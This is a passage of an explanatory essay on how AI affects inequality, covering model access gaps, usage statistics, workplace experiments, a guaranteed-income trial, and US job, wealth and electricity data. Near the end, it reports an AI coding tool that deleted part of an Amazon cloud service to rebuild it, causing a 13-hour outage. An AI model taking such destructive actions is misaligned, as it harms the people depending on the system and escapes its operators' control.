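| 24 months | 100-fold | 16 minutes | 2.7 hours |

A person who stays twelve months behind can delegate tasks ten times longer each year. The leaders remain ten times ahead, but the gap in task length grows in one year from about 24 hours to 245. If task length began doubling faster, the ratio would grow too. Zvi Mowshowitz makes this point in *On Kimi K3* about Chinese models, which are fewer months behind than they used to be, "but the months are denser now".

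The tenfold figure may be too high for most work. Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that tests favour tidy tasks with answers a computer can check, and that the AI agents inside OpenAI and Google handle much shorter tasks than METR's numbers suggest. Mozilla estimated from METR's earlier data that the length of task closed models could handle doubled every 5.5 months. At that rate, someone a year behind would be at a disadvantage of 4.5 to one instead of ten to one. A model that can do tasks twice as long is also not necessarily twice as useful.

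The size of the gap matters most when people compete. If a tenant's agent negotiates a lease with a landlord's agent, the tenant needs one as good as the landlord's. Improvements to the tenant's agent don't help if the landlord's improves as much. Sharp and colleagues cite studies in which stronger agents consistently got better deals from weaker ones. The gap matters in similar ways in lawsuits, financial trading, political campaigns and cyberattacks, and when a freelancer tries to underbid a company with hundreds of agents.

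The delay matters much less when people don't need something better than what others have. An antibiotic that cures a child's pneumonia works just as well if someone richer can get a newer one. Many needs are only partly competitive. A free AI tutor may be all that a student needs to learn algebra, but not to win one of 200 places at a university whose other applicants have something better. Delay can also do harm where nobody is competing, since a patient with a few months to live can't wait for a new medicine to become cheap.

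Nathan Lambert's newsletter Interconnects describes the same division in the market for AI. Once an open model can do a task, the cost of that task collapses, while the best closed models keep making new and more valuable tasks possible. Lambert is among those who still pay for closed models. Kurzweil's optimism is therefore justified for needs that stay the same, while Ting's worry is justified for goods like jobs and influence, where success depends on doing better than others.

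### How many people use AI, and for what

Freedom Bunker reports that OpenAI now has 1.2 billion weekly users, about one in seven people worldwide. It had 100 million in 2023. Alphabet said in October 2026 that Google's Gemini app had passed a billion monthly users. The two figures can't be added, because many people use both and a monthly count includes people who open an app only once or twice. No earlier technology on record reached so many people so quickly, though it helped that most of them already owned a phone or computer.

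Only about one in 18 ChatGPT users paid for a subscription earlier this year. Subscribers can get very capable AI for little money by the standards of rich countries. Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* quotes OpenAI's Noam Brown as saying that GPT-6.2 Astra surpasses the best humans in some fields and costs $20 a month. The standard ChatGPT subscription also cost $20 a month when it began in 2023, so OpenAI has improved the product instead of lowering the price. This is closer to what Ting expected than to Kurzweil's almost free technology. For someone who lives on $3 a day, $240 a year is more than a fifth of their income, so the free version is their only realistic option.

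People mostly use chatbots for everyday help. In *How People Use ChatGPT* (2025), economists from OpenAI and Harvard found that more than 70% of messages had nothing to do with paid work. Practical guidance, information and help with writing accounted for nearly 80% of conversations, and programming for only about 4% of messages. The pattern in the United States was much the same in the summer of 2026. Axios reports that nearly half of American adults use chatbots, most often to look up basic information. Many others encounter AI without choosing to, in search summaries or when a company's chatbot answers their complaint.

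Looking up basic information can still matter a great deal, as when someone asks whether a chest pain needs an ambulance. But people could already find answers to most such questions before chatbots existed, and a better search engine changes far less than a singularity is supposed to.

More people are using AI, and they are relying on it more. Stewart reports that the share of people who use AI nearly every day has more than doubled. Mathematicians have changed their habits even faster. Epoch AI found that authors acknowledged using AI in 4% of new mathematics papers in April 2026 and in 25% in August, and that 6% credited it with a substantial part of the research. This suggests that a profession can take up AI very quickly when the systems become good at its central task. Nurses and builders may not follow within months, though, because mathematicians are a tiny group with excellent tools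 for checking AI's work.

### Rich countries, poor countries and people offline

Microsoft estimated that 24.7% of working-age people in the richer countries it calls the Global North used generative AI in the second half of 2025, compared with 14.1% in the Global South. Use had grown in both since the first half of the year, but the gap had widened slightly. Wealth didn't explain all of the difference between countries, since the figure was 64% in the United Arab Emirates, more than twice that of the United States.

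Countries differ more in how much people use AI than in how many have tried it. In September 2025, Anthropic compared each country's share of Claude use with its share of the world's working-age population. The ratio was about 4.6 for Singapore, a quarter for India and a fifth for Nigeria, so the average working-age person in Singapore used Claude roughly 17 times as much as one in India. Claude is an expensive product that programmers favour, so the gap for free chatbots is probably smaller. Still, Comin and Mestieri found a similar pattern for earlier technologies, which reached poor countries with shorter and shorter delays but were used less there.

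About 2.2 billion people did not use the internet in 2025, according to the International Telecommunication Union, the United Nations agency for communications. Nearly all of them lived in low- and middle-income countries. In high-income countries 94% of people were online, compared with 23% in low-income countries. Most people who are offline live within range of a mobile broadband signal but lack an affordable phone, money for data, electricity to charge the phone, the ability to read, or content worth connecting for in a language they speak.

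Cheaper AI removes only some of these obstacles. A system that talks could help people who can't read, and one that speaks Hausa or Quechua could give them a reason to go online. But if answering a question already costs a fraction of a cent, another 13-fold price cut makes no difference to someone who can't afford a $40 phone. For such people, how many others around them use AI may matter more than whether they can use it themselves. One nurse with a phone and a good diagnostic model could serve a whole village. Sharp and colleagues suggest that governments could provide public agents to help people claim benefits and fill in forms. A clinic or village office could run such an agent for all its visitors, including those without phones.

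## Experiments that gave people AI tools or cash

Economists have given the same AI tool to workers of different ability and measured who improves most. The best-known experiments used models that are now years out of date. They are still useful because they recorded how people used the tools as well as how much they gained, and newer trials have repeated parts of them with better models.

### Weaker workers catching up

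For *Experimental Evidence on the Productivity Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence*, Noy and Zhang recruited 453 professionals early in 2023 and paid each to complete two writing tasks typical of their occupation, such as a press release or a delicate email. After the first task, a randomly chosen half got access to ChatGPT, which then ran on GPT-3.5. Graders from the same occupations marked the work without knowing who had used ChatGPT.

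ChatGPT cut the average time from 27 minutes to 16 and raised quality by 18%. People who had done badly on the first task improved by one or two points on a seven-point scale, while those who had done well kept their grades and finished sooner. The correlation between a person's first and second grades was 0.41 without ChatGPT and 0.14 with it, so a person's own writing ability had much less effect on the second grade.

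Most people with ChatGPT submitted its text with little or no editing. Those who spent longer editing got no better grades, and the group's average grade was no higher than that of ChatGPT's raw output. The gap between good and weak writers narrowed largely because both were submitting ChatGPT's text. That helps a weak writer who has a report due, but it does little for the bargaining power of good or weak writers, since an employer could have got the same report without them.

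*Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2025) describes a longer test, which covered 5,172 customer support agents at a large software company. The company introduced an assistant built on GPT-3 that suggested replies during chats. It did this in stages, so the economists could compare agents who had the assistant with others who were still waiting for it. This is weaker evidence than a randomised trial, because the company decided who got the tool first.

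On average, agents with the assistant resolved 15% more problems per hour. Less skilled and less experienced agents improved by about 30%, and new agents with two months' experience did as well as unassisted agents with more than six. The best agents gained little speed, and the quality of their chats fell slightly. Brynjolfsson and colleagues think the assistant had learned the best agents' habits from past chats and passed them on through its suggestions. Agents seem to have kept some of what they learned, because they still did better during software outages than before they had the assistant.

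The best agents had therefore supplied much of the knowledge that narrowed their lead over other agents. Brynjolfsson and colleagues had no data on wages, so they couldn't tell whether the assistant raised anyone's pay. They also noticed that the top agents followed its suggestions more and more, even though this made their work slightly worse. Later versions of the assistant might then have fewer good examples to learn from.

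Ni, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI in Action*, ran a randomised trial of a similar tool at the Chinese company Alibaba. At the start of each chat, the tool drafted a diagnosis and a solution that the agent could use or ignore. Agents who had received the lowest customer ratings gained most. Among the top fifth, ratings fell and more customers came back with the same problem, so the gap between agents narrowed partly because the best ones did worse. These top agents used the assistant less than others did, so blind trust in it probably doesn't explain their decline. They were handling several chats at once, and using the assistant seems to have kept them away from each conversation for longer.

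All these workers were compared with people in similar jobs. For *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?*, Cruces, Fernández Meijide and colleagues (2026) recruited a wider range of people, 1,174 adults in Argentina, in late 2025. Some had finished only secondary school or gone a little further, and the rest had completed more than half of a degree. Each had to study several documents about a business problem, then write to an imaginary boss to diagnose the problem and propose a solution. A randomly chosen group could use an assistant based on GPT-4.1.

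Without the assistant, the more educated group scored 0.55 standard deviations higher on the task than the less educated group, so its average member did better than roughly 70% of the less educated group. With the assistant, the gap shrank to 0.14. Less educated people who had the assistant scored about 0.7 standard deviations above more educated people who didn't.

Everyone then answered questions about the same problem without AI. Among those who had used the assistant, a gap of 0.20 remained between the education groups. The less educated still did a little better than similar people who never had the assistant, so they had learned something rather than only copying its answers. But participants did much better on this second part only if they had used the assistant heavily and worked hard themselves.

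### Advice that owners had to judge

A trial in Kenya had a very different result. In *The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance*, Otis, Clarke and colleagues (2024) randomly gave about half of 640 small-business owners a GPT-4-based adviser on WhatsApp and the rest a standard business guide. The owners ran businesses such as food stalls, poultry farms and internet cafés, and reported their sales and profits several times between May and November 2023.

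On average, the adviser made no detectable difference. But it reduced sales and profits by nearly 10% among businesses that had been doing worse than the median, and raised them by about 15% among those above it. The loss is statistically more certain than the gain. If the adviser had no effect on the stronger businesses, chance would still produce an apparent effect that large in about 7% of trials.

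Otis and colleagues first thought that the weaker owners had asked for help with harder problems. The published version, *The Uneven Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Entrepreneurial Performance*, instead finds that the two groups asked similar questions and got similar advice but acted on different parts of it. *How AI Helps the Best and Hurts the Rest*, in MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East, gives examples. Weaker owners tended to follow generic suggestions to cut prices and advertise more, which lowered their margins or raised their costs without bringing in enough customers. One stronger owner, who ran an internet café, began renting out gaming accessories, and another, who had a car wash, sold cold drinks to waiting customers.

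The most likely reason the Kenyan result differs from the others seems to be that the business owners had to choose from a list of suggestions, some good and some harmful. ChatGPT gave Noy and Zhang's writers a finished text, which a weak writer could submit as easily as a strong one. Otis and colleagues point out that most earlier experiments used well-defined tasks in which the AI's suggestions were either nearly all helpful or nearly all unhelpful, so users had little to judge. Money may also have mattered, since a struggling owner can cut prices today but may not be able to buy gaming accessories.

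*Automation Experiments and Inequality* (Benzell and Myers, 2025) lists ten studies of how AI affects the gap between stronger and weaker workers. The gap narrowed in seven, including trials with lawyers, consultants and programmers. The other three covered entrepreneurs, investment analysts and competitive debaters, whose work involves a lot of judgement.

### How a gap can narrow and then widen

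Benzell and Myers also offer a model in which the same tool can have both effects as it improves. Suppose a job consists of drafting and judgement, and a worker's output is

Y = √(max(L₁, A) × L₂)

where L₁ is the worker's skill at drafting, L₂ is skill at judgement, and A is how well AI can draft. The worker uses whichever is better, L₁ or A. In the table, the weaker worker has a skill of 4 at both tasks, and the stronger one has 16 at drafting and 9 at judgement.

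| AI's drafting ability | Weaker worker's output | Stronger worker's output | Difference | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 4 | 12 | 8 | 3.0 |
| 16 | 8 | 12 | 4 | 1.5 |
| 64 | 16 | 24 | 8 | 1.5 |
| 400 | 40 | 60 | 20 | 1.5 |

The weaker worker benefits first, and the gap in output between the two workers halves by the time AI drafts as well as the stronger one. After that, both use AI. Better drafting then makes good judgement more valuable, so the gap widens again. A trial of an early AI model may therefore cover only the period when the gap is narrowing. Benzell and Myers measure inequality as the difference in output, as most of the experiments do. Measured as a ratio, the gap narrows partway and never widens again. If AI could also do the judging better than either worker, both would produce the same amount.

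The result depends on which skills tend to occur in the same worker. If the stronger worker has excellent judgment but writes badly, a drafting tool helps that worker first and the gap widens from the start. The model also assumes that people use AI only where it is better than they are. The Kenyan owners who lost money used it where it was worse, so the model leaves out the skill of knowing when to ignore the tool.

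Lichtinger points out in *AI Narrows Performance Gaps* that even a reliable narrowing of gaps within a job would leave open what happens between jobs. In an experiment with consultants at Boston Consulting Group, the initially weaker half improved the quality of their work by about 43% and the stronger half by 17%. But if AI makes every consultant more productive and does nothing for cleaners, inequality could rise between consultants and cleaners while it falls among consultants.

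### When agents do the work

When an AI agent carries out a whole task, the user's skill at that task should matter less, but someone still has to decide what the agent should do and notice when it goes wrong.

*(Im)Paired Programming* (Balepur, Baumler and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 54 computer science students, who had to build a web page for a game like noughts and crosses. Some were randomly assigned an agent that edited their code directly. The others had a chatbot that gave only short, general examples, so they had to do most of the coding themselves. Both tools ran on GPT-4.1. Among students using the chatbot, those who already knew more about web programming built better pages, but beginners using the agent did as well as experts.

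But the agent's users understood their own code much less well, and those with more background knowledge still understood it better than beginners did. When they had to add features without the agent, they did only slightly better than the other group, and that was because they started with better code. The trial is small, but its results agree with those from Argentina that AI can narrow differences in what people produce while differences in their knowledge remain.

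Records of real use suggest that success with an AI programming agent depends more on knowing the subject of the task than on working in software. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analyses about 400,000 sessions with Claude Code, its programming agent, between October 2025 and April 2026. In sessions that produced code, people in software jobs had a confirmed success 34% of the time and everyone else 29%. Sessions with novices in the task's subject ended in a confirmed success 15% of the time, compared with 28% to 33% for people with at least intermediate knowledge. An accountant who had never programmed but knew exactly which rules a program should apply counted as an expert.

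Most of that gain came from reaching the intermediate level, and expertise beyond that added little. If this holds more widely, a good working knowledge of one's job may be enough to use agents well, and skilled users could be a much larger group than a technical elite. The evidence isn't from an experiment, though. Claude rated each person's knowledge by reading the conversation, and people who know a subject may also be better at confirming that a task has succeeded.

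Agents haven't always helped experts. METR randomly allowed or forbade AI on 246 tasks by 16 programmers who knew their projects well (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025, *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*). *From Determinism to Delegation* (2026) notes that AI made the programmers 19% slower, although they had expected it to speed them up by at least 20%. Those tools are now obsolete. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, which follows more than 100,000 programmers through several generations of tools, finds that with the most autonomous agents, the number of changes they make to code rises by 180%, but the number of projects rises by only 50%. The study is observational, but it suggests that much of the extra activity never becomes a finished product.

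In *Choose Your Agent* (2026), 243 people played bargaining games in groups of three, with help from an AI that played better than humans do. The AI could advise them, comment on their plans, or bargain for them. The groups' total gains increased significantly only when the AI could bargain for them, because people with an adviser often ignored good advice. Yet 44% preferred the adviser, and only 19% preferred to let the AI bargain for them.

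An agent that makes better choices than its user would avoid both the Kenyan owners' mistake of following bad advice and these players' mistake of ignoring good advice. It would still need information about what the user wants. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026) cites an experiment by Imas and colleagues in which results still varied substantially depending on whom the AI was bargaining for.

How companies divide work between people and AI may matter as much as the AI's ability. *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) describes a trial in which an AI chatbot handled the routine part of sales calls and passed interested customers to 40 human agents. The skilled agents worked as fast as before or faster. The weaker ones slowed down and reported more stress because they no longer got the easy calls.

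While agents still need supervision, people who know enough to direct and correct them are therefore likely to benefit more than others, and to handle the hardest cases. A superhuman agent that could also work out what its user needed would remove most of this advantage. Two users with equally good agents and equal compute would get similar results, whatever their education. But if neither user adds anything, an employer has no reason to pay either one, as with the writers whose work was no better than ChatGPT's own.

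### Customers and patients

Many people have no say in how someone else uses AI to serve them. In August 2024 Alibaba randomly assigned 302 of 647 customer service workers to supervise an AI agent that handled simple chats by itself. *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) found that chats became shorter, but customers gave much lower ratings to the kind of chats the agent handled. Workers could take over when the agent failed, which worked well for technical problems but less well once a customer was angry. They also gave more of their attention to chats the agent couldn't handle. Customers came back with the same problem within a week after 43% of all chats in the study, and the agent made little difference to how often this happened.

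Patients can benefit from medical AI without using a computer themselves. A Swedish trial randomly assigned about 106,000 women to breast screening with or without AI. The AI was a specialised image reader, not a chatbot. It marked suspicious areas and sent most scans to one radiologist and the riskiest to two. In the comparison group, two radiologists read every scan.

Gommers and colleagues published the full results in *The Lancet* in January 2026. Screening with AI caught 80.5% of cancers, compared with 73.8% without it, and did so without causing more false alarms. About seven more of every 100 women with breast cancer therefore found out at screening instead of later. Cancers that came to light between screenings were 12% less common, but that difference could be due to chance. The trial didn't measure whether fewer women died. Interim results had shown that AI cut the number of scans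 radiologists had to read by 44%.

Every woman in the AI group got this benefit, whatever her income or knowledge of computers, because Sweden offers screening to all women in the relevant age group. In a country with few mammography machines and nobody to treat the cancers, the same software would help far fewer people.

Penda Health runs low-cost clinics in Nairobi. In early 2025, it worked with OpenAI on a study of 39,849 visits to 15 of them. Some clinicians had a tool based on GPT-4o that checked their notes during the visit and warned them about possible mistakes, though they could ignore the warnings. Independent doctors reviewed a sample of the visits and found that clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors than those without it (Korom et al., 2025, *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*).

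Patients in the two groups were about equally likely to say they felt better afterwards. Many illnesses clear up even after a clinician's mistake, so a study would need to be larger or longer to show an effect on health. OpenAI had an interest in the result, since the tool used its model. Still, the study is encouraging after the trial with business owners in the same country. Like the business owners, the clinicians could ignore the advice, but they had medical training, and the warnings were about the patient in front of them. A few dozen clinicians using the tool could also improve the care of thousands of patients who never saw it.

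### A thousand dollars a month

If machines did most of the work, many people might have to live at least partly on payments from others. OpenResearch, a non-profit that Sam Altman helped to fund, ran one of the largest American trials of such payments. From late 2020, it gave 1,000 randomly chosen participants $1,000 a month for three years, with no conditions, and gave the other 2,000 $50 a month for comparison. All the participants were between 21 and 40, lived in Texas or Illinois, and had low incomes. Their households had earned about $30,000 a year on average, so the larger payments raised household income by about 40%.

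*The Employment Effects of a Guaranteed Income* (Vivalt et al., 2024) found that recipients worked about 1.3 hours a week less than the comparison group and were two percentage points less likely to have a job. Their income apart from the payments was about $1,500 a year lower, which left them about $10,500 a year better off overall, before counting a similar reduction in their partners' working hours. They spent most of the extra time on leisure. Stress and food shortages fell in the first year, but the improvement had largely faded by the second, and physical health did not measurably improve.

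The money did not lead most people to give up work or transform their lives. Both findings come from people who still had jobs or could look for one. They also knew the payments would stop after three years, which was a good reason not to quit. Someone whose job no longer existed would need the payments to cover all their expenses for life, and couldn't make up for a cut in the payments by working more.

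A trial of this size also leaves the economy around it unchanged. A thousand people across two states can't push up rents or wages, and their neighbours pay no extra tax to support them. Giving the same sum to every American adult would cost more than $3 trillion a year, about a tenth of the country's output. If wages had collapsed, most of that money would have to come from the owners of the machines, and a trial with a few thousand people can't test whether those owners would keep paying.

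The AI experiments have the same limitation. When Noy and Zhang gave ChatGPT to half of 453 professionals, the demand for writing stayed the same. If ChatGPT made every writer in a country faster, customers might order more writing, pay less for it, or hire fewer writers. With a superhuman system, they might not need to hire writers at all. None of the experiments tested such a system, and comparing people with and without an assistant cannot show how many of either group would still have a job.

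## What data on jobs, wealth and household costs show so far

Payroll records, national accounts and price statistics can show some of what experiments miss, and they cover people who have never used a chatbot. The most detailed figures, from the United States, show no general loss of jobs so far, but they do show fewer openings for young people in some occupations and very large gains for shareholders.

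### Young workers in exposed jobs

*Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) uses monthly records from ADP, a payroll company. Its main sample follows the same firms from January 2021 to June 2026 and covers between 3.5 and 5 million full-time workers each month. The researchers sorted occupations into five groups, using earlier estimates of how much of each occupation's work a language model could take over. They compared employment in November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, with employment in June 2026.

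Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment in the two most exposed groups of occupations fell by about 11% from its 2022 level, while in the other three it grew by about 10%. The exposed occupations therefore had about 19% fewer young workers than if they had kept pace with the others (89 instead of 110 for every 100 in 2022). By the same measure, the shortfall was 15% in July 2025. Experienced workers in the same occupations had no comparable shortfall.

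The 19% mostly reflects employers hiring fewer beginners rather than young workers losing their jobs. Young people already in exposed jobs became less likely to leave them. Growth in less exposed occupations made up for most of the loss, so total employment in this age group fell by only 2%. Across all ages, employment in the sample rose by 6% overall and by 4% in the most exposed fifth of occupations. Base pay followed much the same trend in more and less exposed jobs, though the records leave out bonuses and shares.

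AI's effect on young people's jobs seems to depend on how people use it. Anthropic classifies conversations with Claude by whether the user hands over a task or works on it with the model. Young people's employment fell most in occupations where users mainly handed tasks over, and did not fall in the same way where they mainly worked with the model. By contrast, a monthly tracker by the Stanford Digital Economy Lab (2026) shows that among home health aides, whose physical and personal work AI barely affects, workers aged 22 to 25 have gained more jobs than older ones.

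### Separating AI from other causes

The US Federal Reserve began raising interest rates in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT came out. If occupations exposed to AI depended more on cheap borrowing, they might have stopped hiring beginners even without AI. To check, Brynjolfsson and colleagues compared occupations that were estimated to have reacted similarly to past rate changes. They did the same for remote work and the share of workers with a college degree.

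The table shows how far young people's employment growth in the most exposed fifth of occupations fell behind growth in the least exposed fifth. The data come from firms with records going back to 2018. A range that includes zero means chance could explain the whole gap.

| Compared with occupations similar in | Gap in percentage points | 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (raw comparison) | 17.9 | 11 to 25 |
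| Sensitivity to interest rates | 17.8 | 10 to 26 |
| Remote work | 15.2 | 6 to 24 |
| Education | 9.1 | −1 to 20 |
| All three | 8.0 | −3 to 19 |

Interest rates make almost no difference, partly because the occupations they hit hardest, such as construction, have little exposure to AI. But the estimates of sensitivity to rates date from before 2020 and mainly reflect goods-producing industries, so they may miss how higher rates affected office work.

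Comparing only equally educated occupations halves the gap. Something other than AI may have hurt graduates, such as poorer schooling during the pandemic. Or AI may have hurt them because it is good at what people learn from textbooks, in which case the comparison removes part of AI's effect. Occupations exposed to AI that employ few graduates also lost young workers, which suggests that poorer schooling isn't the whole explanation.

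The pandemic further complicates the comparison. By mid-2020, young people's employment in the most exposed occupations had risen by about 13 points relative to the least exposed. It has since fallen by about 30 points on the same measure. The first 13 points of that fall only reversed the earlier rise, which was gone by late 2022. If employment had simply been returning to normal, the fall should have stopped there, but the gap kept widening for more than three years.

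Other economists have found weaker or earlier effects. Lambert and Schindler studied online professional profiles and job advertisements and found that remote work accounts for much of the apparent link with AI. Brynjolfsson and colleagues tried to follow Lambert and Schindler's method with payroll data and still found a link, so the disagreement may come from the data. Frank and colleagues found that exposed jobs were already deteriorating before ChatGPT. In Denmark, Humlum and Vestergaard linked surveys of chatbot use to official records and found effects on pay and working hours close to zero through 2024. They compared people and workplaces that use chatbots with those that don't, whereas the other studies compared occupations.

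The most serious doubt is about the size of the American effect. In the government's large American Community Survey, the gap between the most and least exposed occupations was only 2.2 points from 2022 to 2024, and chance could explain it. ADP's payroll sample gives 13.2 points for the same period. Part of the difference arises because ADP's sample contains few very small firms. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) explain in *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* that recent changes in how the survey weights its answers also contribute. They add that other government records show a pattern broadly like theirs.

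Diario de León's *El empleo juvenil cae un 16% en las profesiones más expuestas* describes a second American study, which found that programming jobs have grown about three percentage points a year more slowly since ChatGPT's release. A slowdown in the industries that employ programmers did not explain the change, so it seems specific to the occupation.

AI has probably reduced hiring of beginners in some occupations, but the nationwide effect could be much smaller than 19%. It would still matter to the people affected, because a 23-year-old who can't get a first job as a programmer also can't gain the experience that protects older programmers.

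### Employment, pay and productivity in 2026

The latest national job figures look weak, but they don't suggest mass replacement of workers. Employers cut 6,000 jobs in November, when economists had expected them to add 90,000, according to PBS News' *U.S. hiring stalls as employers cut 6,000 jobs in November* (2026). That change is too small to distinguish from zero in a country with more than 150 million jobs. Infokava's *US jobs market unexpectedly stalls* (2026) puts average growth in 2026 at about 71,000 jobs a month, up from about 10,000 in 2025.

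US unemployment fell to 4% in November, but that figure overstates the improvement in the job market. IBTimes UK's *US Payrolls Remain Virtually Flat in November* (2026) reports that the labour force shrank by 178,000 that month, which economists say may reflect retirements and tighter immigration. People who lose their jobs are also taking a long time to find new ones. Infokava reports that 28% of the unemployed have been looking for at least 27 weeks, the highest share outside a recession since 1950. A shortage of openings would produce that result whether or not AI had caused the shortage.

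AI is also creating manual jobs. According to Hindustan Times' *US labor market loses 6,000 Jobs in November* (2026), spending on data-centre construction reached an annual rate of $105.2 billion in October, nearly double the rate a year earlier. Construction firms added 95,000 jobs between January and October and factories added 101,000, after both had cut jobs in 2025. Data centres account for only part of this growth, and the construction jobs last only while companies keep building. REBusinessOnline's *U.S. Employment Falls Well Short of Forecasts* (2026) reports that financial firms have lost 129,000 jobs since May 2025. Much of their office work is exposed to AI, but high interest rates also reduce lending.

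US productivity has not clearly accelerated. Output per hour rose by 2.1% in the year to the third quarter of 2026, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent* (2026). The Tribune's *US labour productivity rises 3.6% in Q3 2026* (2026) gives an annualised rate, which assumes that the quarter's growth continued for a year. Growth has averaged 2.2% a year since late 2019, up from 1.5% in the previous business cycle, but the improvement began before ChatGPT. LinuxInsider's *Experts Warn AI Could Deepen Income Inequality* mentions a February 2026 study in which 90% of companies had yet to report a measurable productivity gain from AI.

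Workers' pay has risen little, if at all, after inflation. Average hourly earnings rose by 3% in the year to November, while consumer prices rose by 3.8% in the year to October. A broader measure that includes benefits and bonuses rose by 1% after inflation in the year to the third quarter. Workers' share of output fell to 53.0%, the lowest since records began in 1947. AI may have contributed, but the share had been falling for years before ChatGPT. Pay also lagged behind output during Engels' pause, but that lag was temporary.

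Employment and pay figures don't measure changes in the jobs people keep. Sarah Fox of Carnegie Mellon University told LinuxInsider that firms can use AI to monitor workers and make them easier to replace, which weakens workers' bargaining position even if no one is dismissed. If software began timing a warehouse worker's every movement, these figures would not change.

### Who owns the gains

The richest 1% of American households held 32.5% of household wealth in the second quarter of 2026, the highest share since the Federal Reserve's records began in 1989. The poorest half held 2.3%. *The Top 1% Now Hold 32.5% of U.S. Household Wealth* (Beren, 2026) attributes the widening gap to stocks, because the top 1% own about 51% of all stocks and investment funds. The Federal Reserve's *Distributional Financial Accounts* (2026) include stock in private companies, so these figures also cover many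 founders' stakes.

wallstreet-online's *Reich gegen superreich* (2026) reports that the richest 0.1%, about 137,000 households, own shares and funds worth $16.15 trillion, and that the poorest half own about $370 billion. If all share prices rose by 10%, a household in the first group would gain $11.8 million on average and one in the second about $540.

Rising share prices have produced most of the recent increase in wealth. In *Move over real estate, Wall St now drives US spending*, McGeever reports that household wealth grew by $12.8 trillion between April and June 2026, and that shares accounted for $10.7 trillion of it. From the end of Joe Biden's presidency to June 2026, it grew by about $26 trillion. According to Fakti's *Wealth boom meets price shock in US* (2026), less than $0.5 trillion of that went to the poorest half, though this still raised their wealth by about 10% before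 inflation.

Nobody can say exactly how much of this came from AI companies, because the Federal Reserve doesn't count them separately and firms like Microsoft also earn money in other ways. McGeever describes an optimistic scenario from Goldman Sachs analysts in which AI-related shares rise by 55% in a year, all others by 20%, and the whole market by 30%. These figures imply that AI-related companies make up about 29% of the market's value and would supply about half of the total gain. AI could therefore plausibly account for a large part of recent gains, but it can't explain most of the inequality, because the poorest half already held only 3.5% of wealth in 1989 and less than 1% after the housing crash.

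Wealth and income have not moved together. The Associated Press' *Americans 75 and older are wealthiest age group, Fed survey finds* (2026) reports that the typical net worth of the richest tenth of families rose by 31% between 2022 and 2025, while income inequality fell slightly, according to a Federal Reserve survey. Wealth and income can diverge partly because share prices reflect the profits investors expect in future. Some of the money that a singularity might bring to shareholders is therefore already part of their net worth, and they could lose it if investors came to expect less. A crash would also affect people without shares. The top fifth of earners account for nearly 60% of consumer spending, by one economist's estimate, and if they spent less, workers such as waiters and builders would have less work.

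### What users get without paying

Free AI contributes little to measured output, because national accounts mostly record what people pay. Economists estimate the missing value as consumer surplus, the benefit people get from a product beyond its price. They offer people money to give up a service for a month and vary the amount to find the least they will accept. In some studies they carry out a few of the offers to give people a reason to answer truthfully.

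Avinash Collis and Erik Brynjolfsson found that American users of generative AI wanted $98 on average to give it up for a month. With 82 million users, that comes to about $97 billion for 2024. AI has improved and gained many users since then, so today's total is probably higher.

This surplus reaches far more people than gains on shares do. A student with a free chatbot gets some of it even if she owns nothing, but it isn't income, so she can't pay rent with it. The average of $98 may also combine a few people who value AI very highly with many who would hardly miss it. Richer people can afford to refuse larger offers, which makes their use look more valuable. People who don't use AI get none of this surplus directly. Barr (2026), in *Will Artificial Intelligence Broadly Raise Living Standards*, cites a Federal Reserve survey in which 43% of workers with a graduate degree had used AI in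 the previous month, compared with 10% of those with at most a high school education.

### Bills, prices and failures

Data centres can raise or lower the electricity bills of people who never use AI. A power grid has large fixed costs, such as lines and substations, and a new customer can help to pay for them. Researchers at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory and the Brattle Group found that between 2019 and 2024, American states where electricity use grew fastest tended to have smaller price increases.

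The effect reverses when demand grows faster than companies can build power stations. PJM, which runs the grid for about 67 million people in the eastern United States, holds auctions to pay power stations to be available when needed. When supply is short, the price rises for every customer. PJM's independent monitor estimated that existing and expected data centres added $9.3 billion to the cost for the year from June 2025. That is about $139 per person served, though businesses pay much of it. Many of these data centres also run ordinary internet services as well as AI. The national average is therefore a poor guide to the effect on a family in Ohio or Virginia.

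The AI boom may also be raising other prices. Fakti, drawing on Reuters, attributes recent inflation partly to AI investment, along with import tariffs and energy costs from the war in Iran. Investors expect the Federal Reserve to respond by raising interest rates again on December 9. Borrowers would then pay slightly more, partly because of technology companies' heavy spending, but nobody has measured AI's share of that cost.

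Failures caused by AI are harder still to count, because companies rarely disclose whether a person or a machine made a faulty change. In February 2026 the Financial Times reported that one of Amazon's cloud services had gone down for 13 hours in December 2025 after engineers let an AI coding tool alter it. The tool had deleted part of the system in order to rebuild it. Amazon blamed an employee's overly broad permissions rather than the AI, and said the failure affected only one service in part of China. Serious cyberattacks would affect far more people, though Epoch AI's polls have found no rise in victims so far.

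### An uneven pattern

The effects of AI that reach the most people, such as free help and slightly higher prices, have been modest for each person. Much smaller groups have felt the large effects, and technical skill doesn't neatly separate winners from losers. Young programmers are among those who have lost opportunities. So far, owning shares has been a surer way to benefit than knowing how to use AI. A retired dentist with a large share portfolio may have gained hundreds of thousands of dollars without ever using it.

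This pattern may be specific to the United States, which has an unusually large stock market and many of the leading AI companies. In a country with neither, people could still use free chatbots, but few would have gained from AI shares. Some could also lose their jobs if American companies replaced call centres abroad with AI, and American payroll records would not include those losses.

### Why calm figures settle little

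Steady employment in 2026 is evidence against predictions of mass unemployment by now, but much weaker evidence against predictions of sudden change in the 2030s. Suppose someone thinks there is a 30% chance of such a change. If steady employment in 2026 was 90% likely whether or not the change was coming, their estimate should stay at 30%. If the theory behind the prediction implied a 50% chance of visible job losses by now, and steady employment was still 90% likely without the change, their estimate should fall to about 19%.

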